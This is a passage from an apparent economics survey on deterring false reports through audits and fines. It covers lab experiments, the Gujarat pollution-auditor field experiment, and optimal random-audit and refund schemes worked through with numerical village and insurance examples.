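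The mix of audits and fines mattered much less when the expected fine exceeded the cost of compliance. Of six comparisons, four showed no clear difference, one favoured probability and one favoured severity. In theory, only people who like risk should respond to the mix in this case, and the experiment had just five of them. With an expected fine of $6 and a compliance cost of $5, between 19% and 32% of students still broke the rule, although doing so lost them money on average. With an expected fine of $8 and a cost of $4, only 15% broke it under one mix and 4% under the other. An auditor who just satisfies the deterrence condition should therefore expect a good number of lies, and setting the expected fine well above the cost of compliance probably matters more than the exact mix.

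Friesen never tested a positive probability below 10% or a fine above $20, and the students knew the exact probability and fine they faced. The experiment therefore does not show whether people neglect small probabilities. It gives some support for raising the fine and inspecting one report in five instead of three in five, but little evidence about inspecting one in a thousand and imposing a ruinous fine on anyone caught lying.

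Results from other experiments are less uniform. Friesen reports that Block and Gerety (1995) had students and prisoners play a price-fixing game, in which students responded more to the size of the fine and prisoners more to its probability. The theory would explain this difference if prisoners liked risk, but when the researchers asked both groups about hypothetical gambles, they found no difference in risk attitudes. Anderson and Stafford (2003) fined people for not contributing to a common fund, and severity again had the larger effect. In Murphy and Stranlund's (2007) experiment on emissions trading, raising the probability from low to high while keeping the expected penalty the same had no effect. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) call the experimental results on cheating mixed. Students do seem to fear large fines more than frequent ones, but an auditor can't assume the same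 of reporters who resemble the prisoners.

### Evidence from crime and traffic

Studies of actual crime tend to find that people respond more to the chance of a penalty than to its size. Nagin (2013) reviews this evidence in *Deterrence* and concludes that adding police, or deploying the same police differently, consistently deters crime, while lengthening prison sentences that are already long has at most a modest effect. He finds the research on capital punishment too poor to be informative about deterrence.

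These studies do not refute Becker's equivalence, because they do not compare changes of equal expected size. They also compare police with prison, while most audit schemes use fines. A doubled fine is due immediately, but extending a sentence from twenty years to twenty-five adds punishment that begins two decades later, and an offender who thinks little about the distant future may hardly notice it. Nagin's list of gaps in the research includes the deterrent effect of shorter sentences and the measurement of people's beliefs about their chances of punishment.

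The crime studies also have to estimate the chance of punishment from past records. Shimshack and Ward (2005), a study of water pollution that Friesen cites, found that past fines deterred plants more than inspections did. But it measured fines by whether the regulator had fined any firm in the previous twelve months. Such a fine may persuade other plants both that the regulator is watching and that its fines are heavy, so the result does not separate the effect of a penalty's chance from the effect of its size.

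Tyler (2025), in a review of research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, notes that perceived risk is often far from actual risk and that behaviour depends mostly on perceived risk. An auditor who doubles its checks without anyone noticing therefore gains no deterrence, at least until reporters learn of the change.

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses speed-camera records that cover the full driving histories of more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70%. A higher fine added little to this effect. The comparison does not hold the expected fine fixed, but it suggests that learning from a ticket that the cameras work matters more to drivers than the size of the fine.

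An audit that misses undeclared income can reduce later compliance. In a laboratory experiment reported in Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, taxpayers complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one, where effectiveness means the share of undeclared income that the audit detects. This may partly explain why Beer and colleagues found that postal audits sometimes reduce later compliance. A taxpayer whose false report passes a superficial check has good reason to lower his estimate of p. An auditor with a fixed budget that checks more reports, but each one less carefully, may therefore lose more deterrence than it gains.

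### Letters that threaten an audit

Tax authorities can raise the perceived probability of an audit by announcing one. In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected Minnesota taxpayers received a letter saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". The penalties stayed the same, so the experiment tested only the effect of probability. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod compared these taxpayers with a control group that received no letter. Those with low and middle incomes increased their tax payments relative to the control group, which implies that some of them had been underpaying.

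The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. Among those who had no income from self-employment or farming and did not pay estimated tax, it was not statistically significant. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, whose own tax experiment was in Denmark, explain why an audit threat may have little effect on such people. When employers report wages directly to the government, the tax authority can match those reports against tax returns and will find any discrepancy without an audit. A taxpayer whose whole income is reported this way may be unable to cheat. His chance of detection is already close to one and depends little on the audit rate.

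An announced audit has far more effect on a self-employed plumber paid in cash than on someone whose employer has already reported his income. An independent record of the facts being reported can therefore replace a high audit rate, and scarce audits do the most good where no such record exists.

The reported income of high earners in Minnesota unexpectedly fell sharply relative to the control group's. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to bargain with an examiner has a reason to open with a low figure. The deterrence condition assumes that an audit establishes the truth. Where the law leaves room for argument and the reporter can afford good advisers, announcing an audit may make the report more aggressive.

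### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most detailed field experiment on false reports took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. The factory hires and pays the audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures emissions and files the readings. In the terms of this theory, the audit firms are the reporters and the board is the auditor.

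*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports strong signs that auditors invented many of their readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. To check the readings, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat them at the same places soon afterwards. The auditors reported 93% of ordinary plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and placed 73% of them just below it (at 75% to 100% of the limit). The engineers found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

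The penalty under the existing rules was already severe. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose his certificate, and the board could void his reports on other plants. But the board thought the audits useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so an auditor had little to fear. The deterrence condition predicts this result when the penalty L is large but the chance p of incurring it is close to zero, even if everyone judges small probabilities correctly.

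The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use him.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
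- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks and their frequency.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

By the last season of the second year, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common at the treated plants than at the others. They had fallen from about 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some deception remained, since auditors still reported that 39% of the treated plants were just below the limit for particles, while the engineers found only 14% there.

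In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at treated plants than at ordinary ones, so different auditors did not cause the change. This also rules out higher pay alone making firms more honest, since a firm could have spent the extra money on accurate work everywhere. The higher fee also did not fully cover the added cost of honest work, since Duflo and colleagues estimate that real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

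The experiment shows that the package worked, but it included too few plants to measure how much each part contributed. The package moved all three quantities in the deterrence condition towards honesty. Random assignment lowered g, because an auditor could no longer win customers by being lenient. The back-checks raised p. The accuracy payments raised L, because an inaccurate auditor could lose up to 17,500 rupees per audit. The experiment does not test Becker's equivalence, which requires p and L to move in opposite directions.

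Reported pollution was higher at the treated plants from the first season, a year before auditors' pay depended on accuracy. Assignment, flat fees and back-checks therefore had an effect without an explicit penalty, although auditors may have feared that the board would exclude them later. When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) relative to the trend. This suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise the introduction of the payments, and the estimate is valid only if nothing else changed at the same time.

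The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker still, and Duflo and colleagues describe it as tentative. Towards the end of the experiment, engineers also made unexpected checks at the ordinary plants. Soon after a check on one of its clients there, an audit firm reported more accurately at ordinary plants, but not at treated ones, where it already expected checks. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that they might be checked at ordinary plants too. If so, the perceived chance of a check changed behaviour by itself, as the speed-camera records also suggest.

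Some parts of the reform would probably fail on their own. Without checks, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or pass it back to the factory. Without random assignment, he would still depend on factories that want a lenient report, even if his work were checked. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the probability of an audit was reasonably high. When penalties are capped, the most useful lesson may be that the body that checks reports can also lower g, the reporter's gain from lying. If that gain is small, neither frequent checks nor a large fine is needed to deter him, and changing who hires and pays him may cost less than either.

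The new system did not make more factories file reports. In each year, about 30% of the treated plants submitted none, and the share among untreated plants was not significantly different. Some of the dirtiest plants may have preferred to risk a penalty for not reporting. If a scheme punishes false reports but tolerates missing ones, the worst offenders can avoid punishment by filing nothing.

The factories responded too, not just their auditors. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the heaviest polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

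The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. Honest audits made violations of every size more visible, but only the plants that then faced a severe penalty had much reason to clean up.

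## Choosing which reports to audit when a liar can lose only what he has

The engineers in Gujarat chose at random which readings to repeat, so they were as likely to check a high reading as a low one. An auditor who has seen the reports can usually do better by checking some kinds of report more often than others. The right rates depend on what the liars stand to lose. If the auditor can take no more than a liar owns, the threat of a penalty is weak against people who own little or who would have to hand over nearly everything even if they reported honestly. Border and Sobel worked out what such an auditor should demand and which reports it should check.

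### What the auditor chooses

In their model, a reporter owns one of a limited number of sums, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The auditor knows how common each sum is, but can find out what a particular reporter owns only by auditing him. It announces three numbers for each possible report xⱼ:

- tⱼ is the tax, which the reporter hands over at once.
- pⱼ is the audit probability.
- fⱼ is what he pays in total if an audit confirms his report. The auditor returns the tax and takes fⱼ instead.

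Neither payment can be more than the reporter owns or less than zero. An honest reporter who owns xᵢ therefore pays, on average,

rᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)tᵢ + pᵢfᵢ.

If he falsely declares xⱼ and escapes an audit, he keeps xᵢ − tⱼ. If an audit exposes him, the auditor takes everything. It has no reason to take less, because a smaller penalty would make lying more attractive. Truth is at least as good as the lie when

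xᵢ − rᵢ ≥ (1 − pⱼ)(xᵢ − tⱼ).

This has to hold for every false report whose tax the reporter can afford. Solving for the audit probability gives

pⱼ ≥ (rᵢ − tⱼ)/(xᵢ − tⱼ).

This is the deterrence condition from the first section, p ≥ g/(g + L). The gain from the lie, g, is rᵢ − tⱼ, what the reporter would pay on average if honest minus what he pays if his lie succeeds. The penalty, L, is xᵢ − rᵢ, what an honest reporter would have kept.

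The auditor partly determines the maximum penalty, because a liar can lose only what it has left him. Each extra unit the auditor demands from an honest reporter raises his gain from lying by one and lowers the penalty by one. If it leaves him nothing, the penalty is zero, and the auditor has to check every report he might be tempted to make.

### A village with three levels of wealth

Border and Sobel illustrate the model with three levels of wealth. In an imaginary village of a hundred people, fifty own 1, twenty-five own 2 and twenty-five own 3. Each audit costs 1. The following scheme raises the most money after paying for the audits.

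| Reported wealth | Tax | Audit probability | Total payment after an audit confirms the report | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | – | 2.2 |

A villager who owns 2 pays all of it but has a one-in-five chance of getting it all back. A villager who owns 3 pays 2.2 and is not audited.

A villager who owns 1 cannot pay a tax of 2, and one who owns 2 cannot pay 2.2, so nobody can exaggerate his wealth and only three lies are possible.

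| Wealth | False report | Gain | Penalty | Lowest audit probability that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6/1 = 3/5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2/2 = 3/5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2/1 = 1/5 |

The scheme audits at exactly these rates, so it deters all three lies, provided that villagers who are indifferent between lying and telling the truth tell the truth. The auditor collects 50 from the poorest villagers, 40 from the middle group and 55 from the richest, for a total of 145. Auditing thirty of the fifty reports of 1 and five of the twenty-five reports of 2 costs 35, which leaves 110.

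An auditor who does not audit at random can only demand a fixed sum and audit everyone who says he cannot pay it. The table compares the three schemes of this kind with the random one.

| Scheme | Collected | Audits | Left after audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 1, audit nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Demand 2, audit every report of 1 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Demand 3, audit every report of 1 or 2 | 175 | 75 | 100 |
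| Random audits, as above | 145 | 35 | 110 |

The second row shows where the audit money goes. When the auditor demands 2, a villager who owns 3 keeps 1 if he is honest. If he claims to own 1, he gains 1 if he isn't audited and loses 1 if he is, so auditing half of such reports would deter him. But a villager who owns 2 keeps nothing if he is honest, so he has nothing to lose by claiming to own 1, and only certain detection will stop him. To deter this group, the auditor has to check all fifty reports of 1.

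The random scheme gives villagers who own 2 something to lose by letting each keep 0.4 on average, which costs the auditor 10. The auditor can then check 60% of the reports of 1 instead of all of them, which saves 20. The auditor also collects an extra 5 from the richest villagers and spends 5 on auditing reports of 2. The total rises by 10.

Random audits do not always raise the most money. If ten villagers owned 1, forty-five owned 2 and forty-five owned 3, a fixed demand of 2 would leave the auditor 180, while the random scheme in the first table would leave only 166. Checking all the poor villagers costs little because there are so few of them, while leaving money with the large middle group costs a lot. Border and Sobel found no simple general condition for when an auditor needs random audits to raise the most money.

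### The general pattern

Border and Sobel call a scheme *audit efficient* if no other scheme raises at least as much money while auditing some reports less often and none more often. Their main result, Theorem 1, describes every such scheme. A brigand who wants the largest profit should choose an efficient scheme, and so should a tax office that has to raise a fixed sum as cheaply as possible. The number of people who own each sum doesn't affect which schemes are efficient, only which efficient scheme to choose, as the two villages show.

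**An honest reporter never pays more after an audit than he would have paid without one.** The auditor can raise the same average payment from him by charging more without an audit and less after one, or the reverse. The first option deters lying better because a liar who escapes an audit also pays the higher tax, while only an honest reporter gets money back after an audit. In the village, the auditor could take 1.6 from everyone who reports 2, audited or not. A villager who owns 3 would then gain 0.6 by reporting 2 and escaping an audit, and the auditor would have to check 43% of those reports. If the auditor instead takes 2 and returns it to honest reporters after an audit, the gain falls to 0.2 and the auditor needs to check only 20%.

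In an efficient scheme, for each report that the auditor might check, either the tax takes everything the reporter owns or an honest reporter pays nothing after an audit. Both are true for reports of 2.

**Reports that carry higher taxes are audited less often.** The auditor gains nothing by checking a report that nobody is tempted to make falsely. If one report carried both a higher tax and a higher risk of an audit than another, every liar would prefer the second, so the auditor could check the first less often without encouraging anyone to lie.

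**Richer reporters pay higher taxes, except that everyone whose report is never audited pays the same tax.** A richer reporter must also pay more on average, taking into account the chance of an audit. If he paid less on average than a poorer one, any lie that didn't tempt the poorer man would tempt him even less, so the auditor could safely demand more from him. If the richer man's tax were lower than the poorer man's, his report would be audited at least as often, and he would pay nothing after an audit because he would have some wealth left after the tax. With a lower tax and at least as high a chance of getting it back, he would pay less on average than the poorer man, which is impossible in an efficient scheme.

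The auditor never checks the highest report, because people gain by lying only if they declare less than they own, and nobody owns more than the highest sum.

If the auditor checks anyone, the poorest people lose everything they own. They could lie only by claiming to be richer than they are, which wouldn't save them money. The auditor can therefore take what they have left and use the money to reduce the number of audits. Border and Sobel call this consequence unpleasant.

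Efficient schemes therefore sort reports into at most three groups. The auditor always checks the lowest reports and takes everything from the people who make them, checks the middle ones at random, and never checks the highest. The village has no reports in the first group, but its fifty poorest people still lose all they own and are audited the most.

Border and Sobel reply that low reports, not low wealth, trigger the audits. But under a scheme that makes everyone truthful, the low reports come from the poor. Their more useful reply is that an auditor can apply a separate scheme to each group it can distinguish, for example by occupation or address. A declared income of $60,000 would then be low for a surgeon, who would face a high risk of an audit, and high for a shop assistant, who would face little or none.

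An auditor who follows the theorem has to consider large lies as well as small ones. In the village, a man who owns 3 is as tempted to claim that he owns 1 as to claim that he owns 2. If the auditor raised his tax to 2.3, he would gain 1.3 by reporting 1 and risk only 0.7, so the audit rate for reports of 1 would have to rise from 60% to 65%. A higher tax on the richest villagers thus leads to more audits of the poorest. Border and Sobel show that deterring everyone from imitating the next type down may not deter larger lies here, although it does in many related economic models.

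The auditor doesn't have to ask about wealth. It can announce that it will audit 60% of villagers who offer 1, 20% of those who offer 2 and none who offer 2.2, and that it will audit anyone who offers a different sum and take everything he has. Each villager does best by offering the tax that the scheme sets for his wealth. Border and Sobel remark that brigands use this method more often than tax collectors do.

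### Cutoffs and fixed demands

A simpler rule is to audit everyone who reports less than a threshold and no one else. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared this *audit cutoff* with the standard assumption that every taxpayer faces the same chance of detection. They found that the cutoff never does worse than uniform random audits and, when taxes and fines are lump sums, is the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully. They also compared the two policies when taxes are proportional to income.

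The village example shows why a uniform audit rate is wasteful. Suppose the auditor demands 2 from everyone who has it. To stop a villager who owns 2 from claiming to own 1, it has to check every report of 1. If it must check all reports at the same rate, it also has to check the fifty villagers who paid in full, which uses up another 50 and yields no useful information.

Reinganum and Wilde's result is compatible with Border and Sobel's frequent finding that random audits are better than audits that are certain to happen. In Reinganum and Wilde's random scheme, the chance of an audit doesn't depend on what the taxpayer reported, while Border and Sobel vary it from one report to the next. Reinganum and Wilde's proof that cutoffs are cheapest also assumes a lump-sum tax, whereas the random scheme in the village does better partly because it charges the richest more than the middle group.

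Border and Sobel state the connection precisely in their first three propositions. They call a scheme *lump sum* if everyone owes the same amount and anyone who owns less than that loses everything.

Proposition 1 says that an efficient lump-sum scheme with any audits needs random ones for at most one report. If the demand is t* and the nearest wealth levels around it are xⱼ below and xⱼ₊₁ above, the auditor checks all reports below xⱼ and none above it. It checks reports of xⱼ with probability

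pⱼ = (t* − xⱼ)/(xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ).

With a demand of 1.5 in the village, the auditor must therefore audit half the reports of 1. The auditor collects 125, spends 25 and again keeps 100. If the demand equals one of the wealth levels, the auditor doesn't need to audit any reports at random. Reinganum and Wilde let income take any value in a range, so the demand cannot fall between two levels.

According to Proposition 2, the converse also holds, so an efficient scheme without random audits must be lump sum. As in Townsend's contract between a firm and an investor, reporters who face no chance of an audit must all pay the same amount. Reporters who are sure to be audited have no profitable lie, so the auditor can take all they have. Kattwinkel and Preusser point out that the auditor's revenue then resembles a lender's under a debt contract.

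Proposition 3 concerns refunds. In an efficient scheme with some audits, if an honest reporter who owns something pays nothing after an audit, the auditor must be checking his report at random. If the auditor always checked it, he would never pay anything. If the auditor never checked it, the tax on that report would also be zero, and everyone else could avoid paying by making the same report.

Cutoffs are common in practice. According to Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), the OECD has described how tax agencies in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States would audit businesses whose key accounting ratios fell outside the limits for their sector. Setting limits by sector follows the advice to judge a report against others of its kind. It is also practical, because officials can apply the limits without drawing lots or calculating a refund.

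### If an audit costs the honest reporter everything

The extra 10 that the village auditor earns from random audits depends on the refund to villagers who own 2. Suppose the auditor instead keeps everything it finds in an audit, whether or not the villager told the truth. A villager who owns 2 would then lose it all by being honest. He would lie and claim to own 1, because that gives him a two-in-five chance of keeping 1.

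The auditor still collects 40 from this group, taking 2 from each of the fifteen it catches and 1 from each of the other ten. But it now audits fifteen of them instead of five, so its total after paying for audits drops from 110 to 100. It could have had the same total by demanding 1 from everyone and auditing nobody.

Proposition 4 shows that changing the taxes and audit rates would not help. If the auditor takes everything after every audit, it can always raise the most money with a scheme that has no random audits. So if nobody believes the auditor will pay refunds, it may as well use a cutoff, whatever refunds it announces.

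### Refunds first, discounts second

Border and Sobel describe what efficient schemes have in common but give no formula for the audit rate. Kattwinkel and Preusser provide one and show the order in which the auditor should use its different ways of rewarding honesty.

In their version, the reporter first hands over everything he declares, y. If he told the truth, the auditor can give him money back, either as a refund after an audit or as a discount when it does not audit him.

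The auditor should use the refund before offering a discount, because only honest reporters receive the refund. A liar who escapes an audit gets the same discount as an honest reporter, so a discount makes the false report more attractive. The auditor should grant one only if the refund has reached its limit and honest reporters would still be paying too much. That limit is y + τ, where τ is the auditor's own money, or *reward fund*. If the fund is zero, the auditor can return only what the reporter paid, as in Border and Sobel's model.

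Let r(x) be the average payment of an honest reporter who owns x. As long as the auditor grants no discount, a liar who reports y and escapes has paid y, and the deterrence condition is

p(y) ≥ (r(x) − y)/(x − y).

The condition changes once the refund is at its limit. An honest reporter now pays some amount t if the auditor leaves him alone and receives τ if it audits him, so r(y) = (1 − p)t − pτ. A liar who owns x pays the same t if he escapes and loses x if he does not. On average he loses px + (1 − p)t, which equals p(x + τ) + r(y). This must be at least r(x), and so

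p(y) ≥ (r(x) − r(y))/(x + τ).

The best audit rate is the lowest that satisfies both conditions for every x above y. The first condition is stricter for low reports, but the second may be stricter for higher ones. People who make low reports therefore receive at most a refund after an audit, while those who make higher reports may also get a discount.

These formulas explain why the best scheme in the village charges the richest villagers 2.2. The table shows what happens at slightly lower and higher charges when the auditor has no reward fund. In each row, villagers who own 2 pay the highest average amount that doesn't tempt them to report 1.

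| Charge to those who own 3 | Average payment of those who own 2 | Audit rate for reports of 1 | Rate for reports of 2 by the first condition | Rate for reports of 2 by the second condition | Left after audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.55 | 55% | 10% | 18.3% | 109.2 |
| 2.2 | 1.60 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 110.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.65 | 65% | 30% | 21.7% | 108.8 |

In the first row, the auditor would like to check only 10% of the reports of 2. But at that rate, an honest villager who owns 2 would pay 1.8 on average even if he got a full refund when audited, so he would rather report 1. The auditor therefore has to take about 1.9 up front instead of 2. This discount also benefits liars, so the auditor raises the audit rate to 18.3%.

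A reward fund can replace the discount. With a fund of 2.5, the auditor could take the full 2, return it after an audit and add a bonus of 2.5. The auditor could then check 10% of the reports of 2 and still charge each group the same on average. A fund larger than 2.5 would not lower the audit rate further, because τ appears only in the second condition.

If the auditor also adjusts its charges to the size of the fund, the best audit rate for reports of 2 is 1/(5 + 2τ). The best rate for reports of 1 is halfway between that rate and one.

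| Reward fund | Audit rate for reports of 2 | Audit rate for reports of 1 | Left after audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 110.0 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 57.1% | 110.7 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 55% | 111.3 |
| 47.5 | 1% | 50.5% | 112.4 |

Most of the audits are of the poorest villagers, and no reward fund can bring their rate below 50%. 

A fund of 47.5, more than fifteen times what the richest villager owns, adds only 2.4 to what the auditor keeps.

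The last column also shows why rewards need a limit. With a larger fund, the auditor can always check slightly fewer reports and promise slightly larger rewards to the reporters it checks. The amount it keeps approaches 112.5 but never reaches it, so without a limit there is no best scheme. Border and Sobel therefore rule out paying reporters more than they handed over, though they concede that setting the limit on net payments at exactly zero is somewhat arbitrary.

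The order of the instruments becomes more complicated if reporters can supply evidence themselves. In a companion paper, *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (2025), Kattwinkel and Preusser let both sides exert effort to obtain proof of what the reporter owns. The auditor again exhausts its instruments in a fixed order, which now divides wealth into five ranges. The auditor's effort still falls as wealth rises, while the reporter's falls at first and then alternately rises and falls from one range to the next.

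### Tax schedules and milder penalties

In the village, the poorest people pay all they own, the middle group pays 80% and the richest pay 73%. *A General Characterization of Optimal Income Tax Enforcement* (Chander and Wilde, 1998) shows that this pattern extends beyond the example. For a variety of goals the tax authority might have, the best tax schedule is generally concave, meaning that each additional unit of income is taxed no more than the one before.

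They also find that these marginal tax rates determine the audit probabilities. A taxpayer who hides a unit of income saves the tax on that unit, so a steep schedule requires frequent audits. In the simplest case, a fixed demand, the auditor takes every additional unit and checks every report below the threshold, but takes no additional units and checks nobody above it. A government that wants the rich to pay a larger share of their income than the poor therefore faces a trade-off between fairness and the cost of enforcement.

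Border and Sobel treat wealth as fixed, so even this trade-off leaves out any effect of enforcement on people's incomes. The village scheme takes 0.6 of the second unit a person owns and 0.6 of the third, and someone who could choose how much to earn might not earn those units.

Chander and Wilde's third finding is that milder penalties make enforcement more expensive, and actual penalties are far milder than the loss of everything. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) reports that the United States typically added a civil penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax for negligence and similar faults, and could add 75% for fraud. Serious fraud could also lead to a fine of up to $100,000 or up to five years in prison. But in the 1995 fiscal year, only 4.1% of the taxpayers whose returns the authorities reassessed after an audit received any penalty.

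If a caught liar must repay the tax and also pay a penalty of 75% of it, deterring lies requires an audit rate of 57%. With a penalty of 20%, the required rate is 83%.

Suppose the village auditor charged each group the same on average as before, but could fine a liar only 75% of what he had underpaid, or whatever he had left if that was less. The audit rate for reports of 1 would stay at 60%, because that lie is large enough for the fine to take everything he has left. A villager who owns 3 and reports 2 saves only 0.2, so his fine would be 0.15 instead of 0.8. The auditor would have to check 57% of the reports of 2 instead of 20%, and would keep about 101 instead of 110. With a fine of 20%, it would have to check 83% of the reports of both 1 and 2, which would leave it 82.5, less than the 100 it could collect by demanding 1 from everyone without auditing.

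## Rewarding reporters whom an audit finds truthful

The village auditor needed fewer audits because it returned the tax to villagers it had checked and found honest. An honest villager's payment therefore depended on whether he was audited, but Border and Sobel's villagers cared only about their average payment, so this risk did them no harm. Rewards can also help when people dislike risk, but the risk then makes them worse off, which limits how large the rewards should be.

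### Contracts without random audits

Townsend studied reporters who dislike risk, but at first allowed only audit rates of zero and one. In his model, a reporter with an uncertain income shares the risk with someone else. They agree in advance which incomes will lead to an audit and how much the reporter will pay at each income. The reporter has to pay a fixed sum if there is no audit, so he asks for an audit only if its cost plus the payment he would then owe is less than that sum.

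The best contract of this kind requires an audit only when income is low, which is when the reporter most needs relief. As a loan, it resembles ordinary debt, with the audit taking place when the firm goes bankrupt and pays less than it promised. As insurance, it resembles a policy with a deductible. The fixed sum is the premium, and the policyholder files a claim only if his loss exceeds a threshold.

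The cost of audits determines how much insurance people get. In one of Townsend's examples, an audit costs a fixed share of the insurance payment. As that share approaches zero, the insurer covers all losses and audits every one, while insurance disappears as the share approaches one.

Townsend showed, using an example with two possible incomes, that random audits can improve on his own contract. Mookherjee and Png extended the result to many incomes and added that the auditor should reward reporters whom it audits and finds truthful.

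### Why certain audits are wasteful

Suppose each person earns 1 or 3 with equal chance and values consumption at its square root. An insurer takes 1 from everyone who reports 3 and gives 1 to everyone who reports 1, so all honest people consume 2. The example leaves out the cost of audits for now.

A high earner who claims to be poor keeps his 3 and receives 1. If he escapes an audit, he consumes 4, which he values at 2. Honesty would have given him 2, which he values at √2, or about 1.414. If the insurer leaves a caught liar with c, the truth is at least as good as the lie when

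√2 ≥ (1 − p) × 2 + p√c,

p ≥ (2 − √2)/(2 − √c).

This is the usual deterrence condition with the gain and the penalty measured in utility.

| What a caught liar has left | Gain from lying, in utility | Penalty, in utility | Lowest audit probability that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 1.414 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0 | 1 |

If the insurer can take everything from a liar, auditing every low report deters far more than it needs to. A high earner would be certain to keep 2 if he told the truth and nothing if he lied. Auditing 29.3% of low reports also keeps him honest and saves 71 of every 100 audits. The saving depends on leaving a caught liar much worse off than an honest high earner. If the law requires the insurer to leave a caught liar with 2, as much as he would have had by being honest, the insurer must audit every low report.

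Townsend observed that the audit probability could come arbitrarily close to zero if utility has no lower bound, since ruin would then be infinitely bad. In practice, though, the probability falls slowly as the penalty grows. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the insurer must still audit 11.6% of low reports when it leaves a caught liar with a hundredth of a unit of consumption, and 6.5% when it leaves him with a ten-thousandth.

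### Why the insurer should pay audited reporters more

So far an honest low earner consumes 2 whether or not the insurer audits him. Suppose the insurer instead pays him slightly less if it does not audit him and uses the savings to pay him more if it does. If it takes ε from each unaudited low earner, it can give each audited one an extra ε(1 − p)/p without changing what honest low earners receive on average.

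As with the refund in the village, a liar gets the lower payment if the insurer doesn't catch him and no reward if it does, so the insurer can audit less often.

The honest low earner now faces a gamble. When the two payments start out equal, the cost of this gamble grows with the square of ε, while the number of audits saved grows in proportion to ε. So as long as audits cost something, a small enough reward saves more than it costs. This holds for any degree of risk aversion.

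The table shows the effect in the example when the insurer can take everything from a liar. In each row, the reward is large enough to keep honest low earners as well off as before. The insurer has to pay them more on average because they dislike the gamble.

| Consumption without an audit | Consumption after an audit | Audit probability | Extra payments per 100 low earners | Audits saved per 100 low earners |
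|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 29.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 2.26 | 28.4% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | 2.58 | 27.5% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 24.4% | 11.1 | 4.9 |

If an audit costs 1, the insurer is about 0.6 better off per hundred low earners in the second row than in the first, and about 6 worse off in the last row than in the first. Even the best reward adds little here. Auditing low reports at random instead of always saved 71 audits per hundred low reports, and the reward in the second row saves the equivalent of less than one more audit.

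Rewards are more useful when the penalty is capped. Suppose the insurer must leave a caught liar with consumption of 1. If it cuts the consumption of unaudited low earners to 1.5, the required audit rate falls from 58.6% to 52.4%. This saves about six audits per hundred low earners and costs 3.3 in extra payments, compared with 11.1 in the last row of the table. More low earners receive the reward under the cap, so each needs a smaller reward and faces less risk.

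But if a caught liar keeps as much as an honest high earner, this reward does not help. The insurer has to audit every low report, whatever it pays the people who make them.

### What dislike of risk changes

In the village, the auditor returned the whole tax to audited villagers who owned 2. If reporters are risk-averse, the auditor should usually return less than the whole tax, because each increase in the reward adds more to the cost of the gamble than the previous increase did.

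Refunding only part of the tax also removes some of the regular patterns in Border and Sobel's schemes. Their proof that richer reporters pay higher taxes relies on a full refund. With a partial refund, the tax need not rise steadily with income, nor the audit rate fall. Townsend had conjectured that the audit rate would never rise with income.

One rule still holds, because it doesn't depend on the refund. A report that requires a higher payment up front doesn't need to be audited more often than one that requires a lower payment.

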